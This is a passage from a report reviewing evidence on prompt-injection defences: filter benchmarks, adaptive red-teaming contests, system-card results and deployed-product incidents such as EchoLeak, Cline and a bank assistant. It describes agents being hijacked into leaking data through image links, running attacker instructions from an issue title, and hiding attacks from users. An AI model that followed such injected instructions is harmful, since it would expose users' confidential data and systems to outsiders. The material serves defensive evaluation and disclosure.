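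Accuracy, the share of all prompts that a filter classifies correctly, can mislead in the same way. Microsoft's accuracy rose from 50 per cent on the prompts alone to 77 per cent on Deepset, mainly because Deepset has a larger share of harmless prompts. Its detection rate hardly changed. Palit and Woods suggest that Deepset's attacks are simpler, or that the tools' makers had trained on them, which may explain Lakera's improvement but not most of Microsoft's.

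Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, compared filters from Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI with one from their employer, Enkrypt AI. On the prompt-injection set, Enkrypt's filter had an F1 score of 0.94, Amazon's 0.85, Microsoft's 0.82 and OpenAI's 0.70. OpenAI's filter, the Moderation API, is designed to detect harmful content, so its low score on injections isn't surprising.

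The results on other sets are harder to believe. On synthetic attack prompts that several of the same researchers helped create, Amazon scored 0.92 and Microsoft 0.01. A gap that wide may mean the two products were running different kinds of check, but Kumar and colleagues don't state the settings. According to their written procedure, they also applied every filter to the model's answer, although Microsoft and Amazon designed their prompt-attack checks for input.

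Amazon's filter had an F1 score of 0.11 on a public collection of everyday prompts, many of which ask the model to play a role such as a travel guide. If all those prompts counted as harmless, the filter must have flagged about 94 per cent of them. Amazon's own example of an injection, the bank assistant told to become a chef, is also a role prompt, so the filter could plausibly mistake harmless role prompts for attacks.

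Wavestone's *Benchmark of AI guardrails solutions* covers Microsoft, Amazon and Google by name and uses default settings for its main comparison. Wavestone is a consultancy with no obvious reason to favour one cloud provider, though it may earn money by advising companies on which to choose. All three filters had F1 scores above 0.80 on a set in which a third of the prompts were malicious, where flagging every prompt would have scored 0.50. Microsoft's filter never flagged a harmless prompt, and Amazon's caught the most attacks. When Wavestone raised the sensitivity of Amazon's and Google's filters, they caught more attacks but also blocked more harmless prompts.

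Wavestone then ran an automated attack tool, and each of the three filters blocked 95 to 97 per cent of the tool's prompts. Wavestone doesn't say how many prompts it used in either test, so the differences between the filters could be due to chance.

Microsoft's filter had F1 scores of 0.53, 0.82 and above 0.80 in three tests from roughly the same period. The tests used different attacks, different proportions of attacks and perhaps different features of the product, so averaging the scores would be meaningless. The Edinburgh result deserves the most weight because Palit and Woods published both error rates and weren't selling a filter, though it is also the oldest of the dated tests.

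### Jailbreaks and injections in one score

None of these four tests gives a separate detection rate for instructions that a third party has planted in a document. Unit 42 used only jailbreaks, and Wavestone's automated attacks were mostly attempts to obtain harmful content or private data. Researchers often group different kinds of attack together on purpose. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (2025), for example, defines prompt injection to include both jailbreaks and indirect injection.

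Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) tested jailbreaks and injections separately in *BELLS-O*. They don't work for a filter vendor, and the UK AI Security Institute helped fund their work. Lakera Guard, on its default policy, caught about 95 per cent of each kind of attack, but it also flagged 14.4 per cent of the harmless prompts in the injection tests and 81.9 per cent in the jailbreak tests. Many of the harmless prompts in the jailbreak tests were innocent requests disguised in the way jailbreaks are, and Waibl and colleagues labelled them harmless because of what the user was asking for. A company that wants its chatbot to block all requests disguised this way might consider many of those flags correct.

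Microsoft's only entry in that benchmark is a filter for harmful content. The best recent evidence on detecting injections in material that agents read comes from tests of open detectors, which anyone can download. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested 15 of them on simulated agent tasks. The tasks came from the benchmarks AgentDojo, which Costa and colleagues also used to test FIDES, and τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. Without running a model, Liu replayed the correct tool calls for each task and recorded what the tools returned, then planted injections, replayed the same calls, and counted any result that changed as injected.

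Liu also used BIPIA, an older benchmark of attacks in emails, tables and answers to coding questions. This table gives the detection rates of four detectors when their thresholds were set to flag 1 per cent of the harmless text in each benchmark. The last column gives the share of harmless AgentDojo tasks that each detector would have stopped at its default threshold.

| Detector | BIPIA | AgentDojo | τ-bench | Harmless tasks stopped |
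|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 59.8% |
| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 17.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 2.1% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 0% |

PIGuard ranked first of the 15 detectors on BIPIA but thirteenth on AgentDojo. In the *BELLS-O* injection tests, it caught 92.1 per cent of attacks and flagged only 0.3 per cent of harmless prompts. A company could reasonably choose PIGuard on its BIPIA and *BELLS-O* results and then find that it missed nearly all attacks when used in an agent.

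Training data explains much of this. PIGuard's developers had trained it on 1,116 examples from BIPIA. Liu tested it on different BIPIA attacks, but they sat in the same kinds of text. Familiar wording alone didn't help PIGuard on τ-bench. Its training data included most of the attacks that Liu planted there, but as short prompts. It caught 52.1 per cent of the tool results carrying those attacks, and 55.8 per cent of those carrying attacks it had never seen. Horizon-Labs had trained its detector on documents and tool results with planted instructions. Liu searched that training data and found no text from the test attacks.

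In *BrowseSafe++* (2026), detection rates fell by about 14 to 16 percentage points when models read web pages as Markdown, a simple text format, even though the pages still contained the whole injection.

The share of an agent's tasks stopped by false alarms can also be higher than the false positive rate, because an agent reads several results per task and a single flag can stop the task. PIGuard flagged 29.5 per cent of harmless AgentDojo results, which would have stopped 59.8 per cent of the tasks. One flagged result was a message confirming that a password had been updated.

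### Testing the model and its filters together

An attack that passes the input filter can still fail, because the model may refuse or an output filter may block the answer. In Unit 42's test, 51 jailbreaks passed Platform 1's input filter, but only five of them produced harmful answers. When Unit 42 switched off the input filters, the model refused 109 of the 123 jailbreaks by itself. The platforms' output filters stopped nine, 13 and eight more, leaving five, one and six harmful answers. (Another of Unit 42's tables gives much lower figures for the output filters.)

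Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, tested the whole pipeline. They applied published jailbreak techniques to 417 harmful requests, ran filters on both the prompts and the answers, and counted an attack as passing only if the filter flagged neither. In one test, they used OpenAI's moderation service to filter GPT-4 Turbo's prompts and answers against a technique that disguises the request as a programming task. The service flagged only 1 per cent of the prompts but 53 per cent of the answers. The remaining 47 per cent passed, though the true attack success rate may be lower because some of those answers were probably refusals or useless.

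Xin and colleagues conclude that earlier research may have exaggerated the danger of jailbreaks by testing models without filters. That seems right for the techniques they tested, since nearly every one could be detected by at least one filter. But the most effective filters also flagged many harmless requests. Xin and colleagues paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic, for example a request to make a bomb with a request for a history of bomb technology. OpenAI's reasoning model o3, acting as a filter, flagged 14 per cent of the harmless requests, and Meta's Prompt Guard flagged all of them. OpenAI's moderation service flagged 5 per cent. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) reports 2.2 per cent for the same service on a different harmless set, so the false positive rate also depends on which prompts are used.

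These pipeline results are less reassuring for indirect injection. Safety training helps a model refuse a request for bomb instructions, but an injected instruction to forward a price list looks like ordinary office work. A model may also follow an injection that it can detect. *BrowseSafe++* tested 15 models on detecting injections in web pages and, separately, on carrying out tasks using the pages. In 74 per cent of the cases where a model followed an injection, the same model had flagged it in the detection test. A separate check before the task might therefore have prevented many of those failures.

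### Old attacks and changing filters

Published results for hosted filters go out of date quickly. For example, Amazon launched its Standard tier three months after Unit 42 finished testing. A provider can change a hosted filter without the customer noticing, so a detection rate from 2024 may now be too low or too high. Palit and Woods propose running the same prompts repeatedly to track such changes. That would show whether a filter had improved on those prompts, but it might have improved only because the provider had added them to its training data.

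A fixed set of attacks also becomes dated once researchers publish it, because developers can train on it and attackers can move on to other methods. Palit and Woods acknowledge that they modelled their prompts on researchers' attacks and don't know how closely these resemble what criminals send.

A company could instead measure the filter on its own traffic, but someone has to decide which flags were correct, and privacy rules may prevent anyone from reading the messages. In *CorrectGuard*, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026), all of Microsoft, tried to get round this by training models to predict when a guardrail was wrong. They used three open guardrails as stand-ins for hosted ones. Across 13 public datasets, the guardrails missed on average between 46 and 59 per cent of the items they should have flagged. The best predictor was up to 25 percentage points more accurate than assuming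 the guardrail was always right, but its performance varied sharply between datasets. For now, a company that can't read its own traffic can only roughly estimate how many attacks its filter misses.

Liu treats every detection rate in the study as an upper bound, because a real attacker could adapt to the detector.

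## Red-teaming by attackers who adapt to the defence

If a fraudster's prompt-injection email has no effect on a purchasing assistant, the fraudster can reword it and send another. To find out how well a defence would withstand this, testers have to let people or programs attack it repeatedly, using the result of each attempt to revise the next.

Red-teaming results depend heavily on what the attackers know and how many attempts they get. In some tests, attackers see the user's whole conversation and know which filter they face, while in others they get almost no information.

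The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared existing attacks with attacks developed for a specific model, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet released in October 2024. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes the tests, which used AgentDojo's simulated office tasks. The strongest existing attack hijacked the agent 11 per cent of the time. Red-teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model on some of the tasks and tested them on tasks they had held back. The best new attack succeeded 81 per cent of the time.

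The red-teamers developed the new attacks only on office tasks, but the attacks also worked in AgentDojo's travel, banking and Slack settings. So a real attacker may not need to know much about the target's software.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr and colleagues, October 2025) also found that adaptive attacks can easily bypass defences that had reported attack success rates of zero, according to *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026).

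### LLMail-Inject

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest that Microsoft researchers organised around a simulated email assistant. Each contestant played an outsider who could send one email at a time to an office worker. The worker then asked the assistant to summarise recent emails or answer a question about them. To succeed, the outsider's email had to be among those the assistant read, get past the defence, and make the assistant send a specified message to a specified address. In one of the four settings, that message had to include a profit forecast from someone else's email.

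Contestants knew which defence they faced and roughly how it worked. After each submission they learned which stages it had passed, and failed attempts carried no penalty. They could not see the assistant's replies, its system prompt or the exact name of its email tool.

The main phase ran from December 2024 to February 2025 and drew 370,724 submissions from 621 registered participants. A second phase that spring, with stronger defences, brought the totals to 839 participants and 461,640 submissions.

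Fewer than 1 per cent of submissions in the main phase succeeded completely. Wording that got past a detector also tended to be less effective on the model. About 19 per cent of the emails that a defence flagged triggered the email tool, compared with only 4 per cent of those that went undetected.

The defences included Microsoft's own Prompt Shields and Spotlighting. Another, TaskTracker, looks for changes in a model's internal activity that suggest it has drifted from the user's task. The "LLM judge" was a language model instructed to flag injections. The table gives the share of teams that eventually beat each defence in the profit-forecast setting with GPT-4o-mini, the average number of submissions before a successful team's first win across all settings, and each detector's detection rate when the organisers later reran the main phase's attacks:

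| Defence | Teams that beat it | Submissions before first success | Detection rate in the rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Shields | 60% | 89 | 60% |
| Spotlighting | 53% | Not given | Not a detector |
| TaskTracker | 44% | 159 | 76% |
| LLM judge | 32% | 506 | 99% |
| All together | 17% | Not given | 99.8% (detectors only) |

Most teams that attacked Prompt Shields in this setting got past it, even though fewer than 1 per cent of submissions succeeded. A company that heard only the submission rate could feel safer than it should. The averages in the third column leave out teams that gave up, so they understate how hard each defence was to beat.

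Prompt Shields was the weakest detector, a believable result because it is a Microsoft product and the team was largely Microsoft staff. An updated version caught 68 per cent of attacks from the main phase but only 49 per cent from the second, when contestants had become better at disguising them. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest that such classifiers confuse attacks with the instructions that ordinary emails contain. The LLM judge did much better but costs much more to run. The organisers set each classifier to flag fewer than 5 per cent of harmless test items during the contest, but a false positive rate anywhere near that would be intolerable in a busy office.

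In the second phase, nobody beat the full set of defences on GPT-4o-mini. The organisers had changed several things at once, including the classifiers and the system prompt, and had added a new list of blocked attacks, so the results don't show which change mattered most. The phase also attracted only a quarter as many submissions as the first.

Some of the contest's attacks still worked against newer models. GPT-5 had followed at most 0.2 per cent of injections on older agent benchmarks, but it followed 22.8 per cent of the contest's, even when set to reason at length. Abdelnabi and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 write 500 new attacks based on the techniques that had worked. Without feedback or revision, 90 succeeded against GPT-5.4-mini and 10 against GPT-5.2. An attacker with a capable model can therefore automate some of what the contestants did by hand.

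### The Gray Swan competitions

Gray Swan, an AI security company, runs public contests with the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an early contest in which people competed for money to make agents break their rules. The attacks included both prompt injection and attempts to obtain malicious code, misinformation and violent content. In one example, a user talked a medical assistant into revealing another patient's records.

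A later contest focused on indirect injection. Over three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models for a share of $40,000. The 41 scenarios covered agents that use tools, write code or operate a computer through its screen. Contestants controlled one piece of outside text, such as an email or a comment in a code file, and could read the whole conversation leading up to it. They knew which harmful action they had to trigger. The contest tested the models themselves, and Dziemian and colleagues do not describe a separate injection filter.

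Contestants successfully attacked every model. The attack success rate ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. But of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 13 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

These rates depend on which attacks Dziemian and colleagues counted. Contestants could try an attack, look at the agent's response, and submit the attack for judging only if it seemed to have worked. The success rate was 3.2 per cent for all attempts and 12.8 per cent for submitted attacks.

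In nearly every scenario, a successful attack also had to leave nothing in the agent's final answer that would alert the user. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16 per cent of attempts, roughly twice the official success rate for attacks on it, but in nearly half of those cases its answer revealed the attack or failed another condition. A warning in the answer may come too late if the agent has already sent a payment or deleted a file.

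Gray Swan then replayed 2,679 successful attacks against all the models. The 44 attacks that had worked against Opus 4.5 succeeded on the other models between 44 and 81 per cent of the time, while none of those collected against Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. One contestant's template worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models with only small changes. An attacker who finds a way past the most resistant model can probably reuse it widely.

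CAISI helped analyse the data. Its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that, in separate CAISI tests, models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were easier to hijack than leading American ones. In the Gray Swan contest, DeepSeek V3.1 failed in every scenario it faced, but so did the American model Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### What the providers' system cards report

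AI companies publish system cards, documents that describe how they tested a new model. The most detailed recent injection results are in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September. (Anthropic replaced both models with version 5.2 on 9 November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).)

For the coding tests, Gray Swan ran Shade, its automated attacker. It had trained Shade on the same 40 scenarios against earlier Claude models, and it allowed 200 attempts at each scenario. Gray Swan also ran a stronger version, trained for longer and on more varied attacks. Anthropic reports the results with and without its injection probes, which check what a tool returns before the model acts on it. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded when the models could reason before answering:

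| Model | Original attacker, no probes | Original attacker, probes on | Stronger attacker, no probes | Stronger attacker, probes on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26 | 2.05 | 56.87 | 12.80 |
| Fable 5 | 9.70 | 2.42 | 86.87 | 34.09 |
| Opus 5 | 2.68 | 0.39 | 90.93 | 18.21 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 19.47 | 15.76 |

Opus 5 looked more than three times as resistant as Fable 5.1 against the original attacker, but against the stronger one it was the least resistant of the four models without probes. A customer who used the older test to choose between the two would have picked the one less resistant to the stronger attacker.

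The probes cut the stronger attacker's success against Fable 5.1 by about three-quarters, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios.

One safeguard weakened another. When a classifier suspects that a request involves hacking, Anthropic passes it to an older model, Opus 4.8. In the Fable 5.1 test, all of the stronger attacker's successful attacks hit Opus 4.8, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a success. This is encouraging for Fable 5.1, but those requests weren't a random sample, because the classifier had sent the ones that looked most like hacking to Opus 4.8. Customers can't choose to use only Fable 5.1, so the combined attack success rate for both models is a better measure of the product's security. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

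The results were much better when the agent operated a computer through its screen. Shade succeeded in two of 2,800 attempts against Fable 5.1, with or without probes.

Anthropic ran the browser test itself. It generated attacks against the older Opus 4.7 and then used them on newer models in 110 simulated web environments, with ten attempts in each. Without safeguards, 2.64 per cent of attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1 and 2.09 per cent against Opus 5. With the probes and a second classifier that blocks dangerous actions, none succeeded against either model.

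The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* treated the absence of failures in an earlier set of 129 browser scenarios as a possible breakthrough. The later results don't justify that much optimism. Attacks built for Opus 4.7 don't adapt to a newer model's safeguards, and no failures in 110 scenarios is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to 2.7 per cent of scenarios. The coding results also show that a low failure rate can rise quickly when the attacker improves.

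Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the model matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every injection test but was more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

OpenAI and Google disclosed less than Anthropic in the documents VentureBeat compared, which covered GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Opus 4.6. OpenAI gave scores on injection benchmarks but did not break them down by type of agent or show how they changed with repeated attempts. Google reported improvements over its earlier models without giving absolute rates. A customer with only those documents could not have worked out how either company's model would fare against a persistent attacker. Both companies have released models since then and may now publish more.

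### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, so that the outcome of one reveals nothing about the next. The chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99^100). The chance reaches 50 per cent at 69 attempts and 95 per cent at 299.

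Real attempts are rarely independent, so published rates usually can't be compounded like this. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from an earlier Gray Swan benchmark for one, ten and 100 attempts. CAISI repeated each of five attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet 25 times. The table compares their figures, and Anthropic's for Fable 5.1 against the original coding attacker, with what the formula predicts:

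| Test | Success rate per attempt | Attempts | Predicted if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, five attack tasks | 57% | 25 | Almost 100% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, coding, probes on | 2.05% | 200 | 98% | 45% of scenarios |

The formula overestimates all four, mainly because it uses an average success rate, which hides differences between scenarios. For example, if each attempt has a 2 per cent chance of success in half the scenarios and no chance in the other half, the average is 1 per cent. After 100 attempts, the attacker has an 87 per cent chance of having succeeded in each vulnerable scenario and none in the rest, for an average of 43 per cent, but the formula gives 63 per cent. Extra attempts help less than the formula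 predicts because most are spent on scenarios that the attacker has already broken or cannot break.

Learning has the opposite effect, because an attacker who studies each failure should do better on the fiftieth attempt than on the first, whereas the formula assumes the same chance of success every time. In the Gray Swan contest, the number of successes rose roughly in line with the number of attempts, with sharper rises for some models when someone apparently found a technique that worked widely. A provider can reduce the number of attempts by detecting repeated attacks and closing the account they come from.

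The most useful figure for a company is the measured success rate of attacks after many attempts on tasks like its own, broken down by the harm each attack would do. CAISI's five attacks ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom, and some succeeded far more often than others. An average over the five would therefore be a poor guide to the risk of ransom.

### Do these tests exaggerate the danger?

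Anthropic describes its Shade tests as deliberately generous to the attacker. A real attacker doesn't usually know the target's exact set-up, and each extra attempt makes getting caught more likely. Dziemian and colleagues likewise call their rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because real attackers seldom see the whole conversation. These tests also assume that every document contains an attack, whereas most of the emails an office assistant reads contain none. An attack success rate therefore doesn't measure how likely an ordinary user is to be attacked successfully.

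Attackers can often practise away from the victim's system. A hosted service sells the same model and filters to thousands of customers, so an attacker can open an account, refine an email against a copy of the target's set-up, and send the victim only the version that works. The victim's provider might then see just one attempt. Attacks also move easily between models and tasks, which makes this approach more practical.

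An attacker can also send the same email to many people. If it reaches 1,000 similar assistants and succeeds 1 per cent of the time, it will compromise ten of them on average. That average stays the same if the assistants tend to fail together, but the actual number could then vary widely.

The contests may understate the danger in some ways. Contestants could not continue an attack over several turns, and they competed for a share of $40,000, while criminals trying to steal from a company may stand to gain more.

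The objection is strongest for an assistant that only summarises newsletters, but it is weak for a company's agent that can make payments or read customer records, because an attacker has good reason to put in the effort these attacks require.

According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a model from the AI company Reflection, Gray Swan has begun a more realistic three-week test. It offers large prizes for indirect injections against the agent software that companies run, instead of simulated scenarios.

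### Which trends are comparable

Two success rates are comparable only if the attacker, the scenarios, the number of attempts and the safeguards are the same. Comparisons within Anthropic's September system card come close. It includes results from a Gray Swan benchmark of 1,804 attacks taken from the public contests, and gives the chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts:

- **Fable 5.1:** 1.0 per cent
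- **Opus 5:** 4.8 per cent
- **Fable 5:** 6.5 per cent
- **Gemini 3.7 Flash,** the most resistant model from another company: 9.2 per cent
- **Most other companies' models:** 24 to 53 per cent

Gray Swan ran the benchmark, and Anthropic left out models that contestants had attacked directly, since the attacks would fit those models best. Anthropic's models had their usual classifiers on but not the injection probes, while rivals' models ran on public services that may have had extra safeguards. The gap between Anthropic and most of its rivals is too wide for small differences in set-up to explain. The exact figure for Fable 5.1 is less certain because it comes from only five successes in 7,124 runs. The attacks are also fixed, although the people who wrote them adapted them as they went.

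Comparisons between system cards are much less reliable. The Decoder reported 2.0 per cent for Opus 5 after 15 attempts on an earlier version of this benchmark. By September the figure was 4.8 per cent, after Anthropic had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to its report and begun counting answers from fallback models. Anthropic also says that it mislabelled some results in previous cards, because models that were supposed to answer without reasoning had been reasoning.

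Google's models seem to have improved as well. When Gray Swan replayed its contest attacks, 45 per cent worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16 per cent on Gemini 3 Pro. Part of that drop may be because contestants had developed some of the attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro and none on Gemini 3 Pro.

More capable models are not reliably harder to hijack. Across the contest's models, Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak link, which could easily be due to chance, between scores on a difficult science exam and resistance to injection. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, had similar exam scores, but attacks succeeded 8.5 per cent of the time against Gemini and 4.8 per cent against Kimi. Resistance seemed to depend more on how each developer had trained its models.

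## Prompt-injection failures reported in deployed products

Vulnerability reports can show whether an injection would get through a product people rely on at work, which most red-teaming contests can't because they use simulated companies. Typically, a researcher finds a weakness in a real product, tells the company privately, and publishes the details after the company has fixed it. Many of these flaws get a CVE number, an identifier in a public catalogue of security flaws.

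Vulnerability reports show that an attack was possible, but not how often it would have worked or how many other attacks the product's filters had stopped. Counting reports doesn't help much either, because researchers spend most of their time on well-known products. Outsiders also can't repeat the test once a hosted service has been fixed, because the provider replaces the faulty version for everyone at once.

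### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found a way to steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Outlook, Word and Teams. They called it EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). An outsider only had to send an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asked Copilot a work question, Copilot could retrieve the email along with internal files, follow the instructions, and put confidential details into the web address of an image. The employee's software then contacted that address automatically.

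*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes three relevant safeguards in Copilot. A classifier looked for injections, but the email read like an ordinary request to a colleague and got past it. A second filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but it didn't recognise every form of link. The third safeguard allowed the browser to load images only from approved sites, but one of the approved Microsoft services could pass a request on to an outside address. The classifier was a probabilistic defence, while the other two safeguards were fixed rules that failed because they had gaps.

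Microsoft tried to fix the Copilot vulnerability in April, found further problems in May, and resolved it on its own servers before Aim published in June. In *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025), Aim's Adir Gruss said that five months for a fix was "on the (very) high side". He also said that the team had spent about three months reverse engineering Copilot.

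Microsoft said it fixed the EchoLeak flaw before it affected any customers. The US cybersecurity agency CISA listed exploitation as "none" three days after publication, according to GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025). Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first real-world exploit of its kind. It did affect a deployed product, but it had no known victims because the only known attackers were researchers.

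The severity scores don't measure frequency either. Microsoft gave EchoLeak 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Both agreed that the attack was easy to carry out and exposed confidential data, but they disagreed about whether its effects spread beyond the vulnerable component and whether the attacker could alter anything.

A successful attack might leave the victim with nothing to notice, so "no known exploitation" is limited reassurance. The EchoLeak email could include an instruction for Copilot not to mention it. In ShadowLeak, a similar flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, the stolen data would have left from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's employer might have seen no trace of it on its own network. Researchers reported ShadowLeak in June 2025 and OpenAI fixed it in early August, again with no known victims, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis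 of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Usually only the provider has the logs needed to tell whether anyone exploited a flaw before researchers found it.

### Why fixes restrict consequences

EchoLeak used the same basic route as the image leak that Johann Rehberger reported to Microsoft. It is easier to stop such leaks by having the software refuse to contact unapproved addresses, whatever the email contains, than by training a classifier to recognise every possible wording of the instruction. Microsoft writes that it doesn't rely on blocking every injection, and compares its approach to the protections that keep ordinary programming errors from becoming break-ins. It also says that it looks for variants of a leak after a report, and that it has blocked certain untrusted links as well as images.

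It did not find all the variants. In June 2026 the security company Varonis disclosed SearchLeak (CVE-2026-42824), which could have let an attacker steal emails, calendar entries and files from Microsoft 365 Copilot's search. The victim had to click a link, but The Next Web noted that web filters were unlikely to flag it because it led to a genuine microsoft.com address. The data again left through an image request, this time via Microsoft's search engine, Bing. Microsoft patched the flaw, and WinBuzzer's *Microsoft Patches Copilot SearchLeak Data-Theft Flaw* (2026) found no public evidence that anyone was exploiting it at the time of disclosure.

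A rule about where data can go therefore protects it only as well as the rule's exceptions allow. Improving the rule still seems more worthwhile than improving a classifier, because closing a gap in the rule stops every malicious email that relied on that gap, while an attacker may get past a retrained classifier by rewriting the email.

Providers restrict consequences in three main ways, and users pay something for each.

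An injection can usually reach whatever the user has permission to access. Microsoft lets administrators label sensitive files and stop Copilot from summarising them, but someone has to do the labelling, and Copilot becomes less useful for the documents that matter most. Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft's patches also added options to stop Copilot from reading external messages in some contexts. That would have stopped the EchoLeak email, but an assistant that can't read suppliers' emails is much less useful to a purchasing manager.

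Blocking outside images and links prevents the assistant from leaking data through them. It also prevents the assistant from showing product photos or linking to its web sources, unless the provider has approved the site. Each approval makes the product more useful but adds another route through which data could leak.

**User confirmation.** Copilot can draft an email in Outlook, but the user has to send it. This step takes time and protects only users who read what they approve. The product must also be able to verify that a person clicked. In July 2026 Manifold Security reported that another browser extension could forge the click that starts any of nine built-in tasks in Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, and so make Claude read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and calendar. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Manifold rated the flaw high severity by default, and critical for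 users who had turned on "Act without asking". The attacker didn't need to plant any text for Claude to read, so this was a failure of the consent check more than a prompt injection.

A tool can also become unsafe after a user approves it. SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) describes an April 2025 demonstration by the security company Invariant Labs, in which a malicious add-on could redirect messages sent through a WhatsApp tool the user had already approved. The user would not have had to approve the add-on.

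### Cline, where someone did break in

Cline makes a coding assistant. In December 2025 it set up an AI agent, running on Claude, to sort the issues (bug reports and requests) on its public GitHub page. Anyone could post an issue, and the agent could run commands on its host machine.

Cline had allowed the agent to read the company's code but not change it. However, the agent shared temporary storage with the process that publishes new versions of Cline, which gave an intruder a way to reach the publishing credentials. The researcher Adnan Khan reported the problem on 1 January 2026. Cline didn't act until Khan went public on 9 February, and then removed the agent within 30 minutes. While replacing its credentials, Cline deleted the wrong one and left an exposed one active.

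On 17 February someone used that credential to release an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool. For about eight hours, anyone who downloaded it also got OpenClaw, a separate AI agent, installed on their computer. Cline's *Post-mortem* says the release contained no malicious code, that nobody accessed user data, and that the actual impact was low. But the intruder could have installed something much worse.

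Cline explains how an injection could have exposed the credential, but doesn't say that the intruder used one. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026) traces the break-in to a particular GitHub issue with an injection in its title. That makes Cline the best-documented case here of an injection leading to an unwanted change on other people's computers. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads. The number of affected machines may be lower than the 4,000 in the headline, because one machine can download a package more than once.

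Cline responded almost entirely by limiting the damage a successful injection could do. It removed the AI sorting, so people have to sort the issues again, and it limited any future version to reading without running commands. It also stopped using long-lived publishing credentials. Cline did not announce a better injection detector, and one wouldn't have helped with the credential it forgot to cancel.

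### A bank's assistant and a personal one

Bunq, a Dutch digital bank with more than 20 million customers, has an assistant that answers customers' questions about their accounts. The security company Blue41 found that an attacker could send a customer €0.02 with instructions in the payment description. When the customer asked about recent transactions, the assistant would read the description and could present a phishing message inside the bank's own app. *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) describes this as a finding from testing, after which Blue41 helped Bunq secure the assistant. Blue41 sells such work, so it has a reason to publicise the danger, but the weakness is plausible because the assistant would struggle to explain a customer's spending without reading payment descriptions, which strangers can write.

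However, one assistant withstood a public test. Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email Fiu, a personal assistant built on OpenClaw, and try to make it reveal a secret file. Fiu ran on Claude Opus 4.6 with only a few lines of security instructions. More than 2,000 people sent over 6,000 emails, but the secret never leaked. Irarrázaval came away less worried about prompt injection (*What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*, 2026).

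That is encouraging, but Fiu had an easier job than most assistants. It had instructions not to reply to emails, so attackers got little of the feedback that contestants in red-teaming competitions use to improve. Nearly everything it received was an attack, and after about 500 emails it noted in its memory that this looked like a security exercise. Irarrázaval also found that obvious attacks made Fiu treat later emails in the same batch as suspect, and had to switch to processing each email separately. A working assistant gets one hostile email among hundreds of honest ones, many of which it has to act on.

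The attacks led Google to suspend Fiu's email account for three days, and processing the emails cost more than $500. An attacker who only wants to disable an assistant may not need a successful injection.

### Attacks in the wild

Researchers' demonstrations can't show what criminals are doing. One of the first large searches for injections on the public web is by Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, and their colleague Pellegrino. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses for nearly 4,000 typical injection phrases and checked the matches. They confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. With two further sources, which scan for machines connected to the internet, the total came to 15,387 injections. The table shows what the injections were for (some had more than one purpose):

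| Purpose | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupting the AI system, mostly by making it output nonsense | 8,894 |
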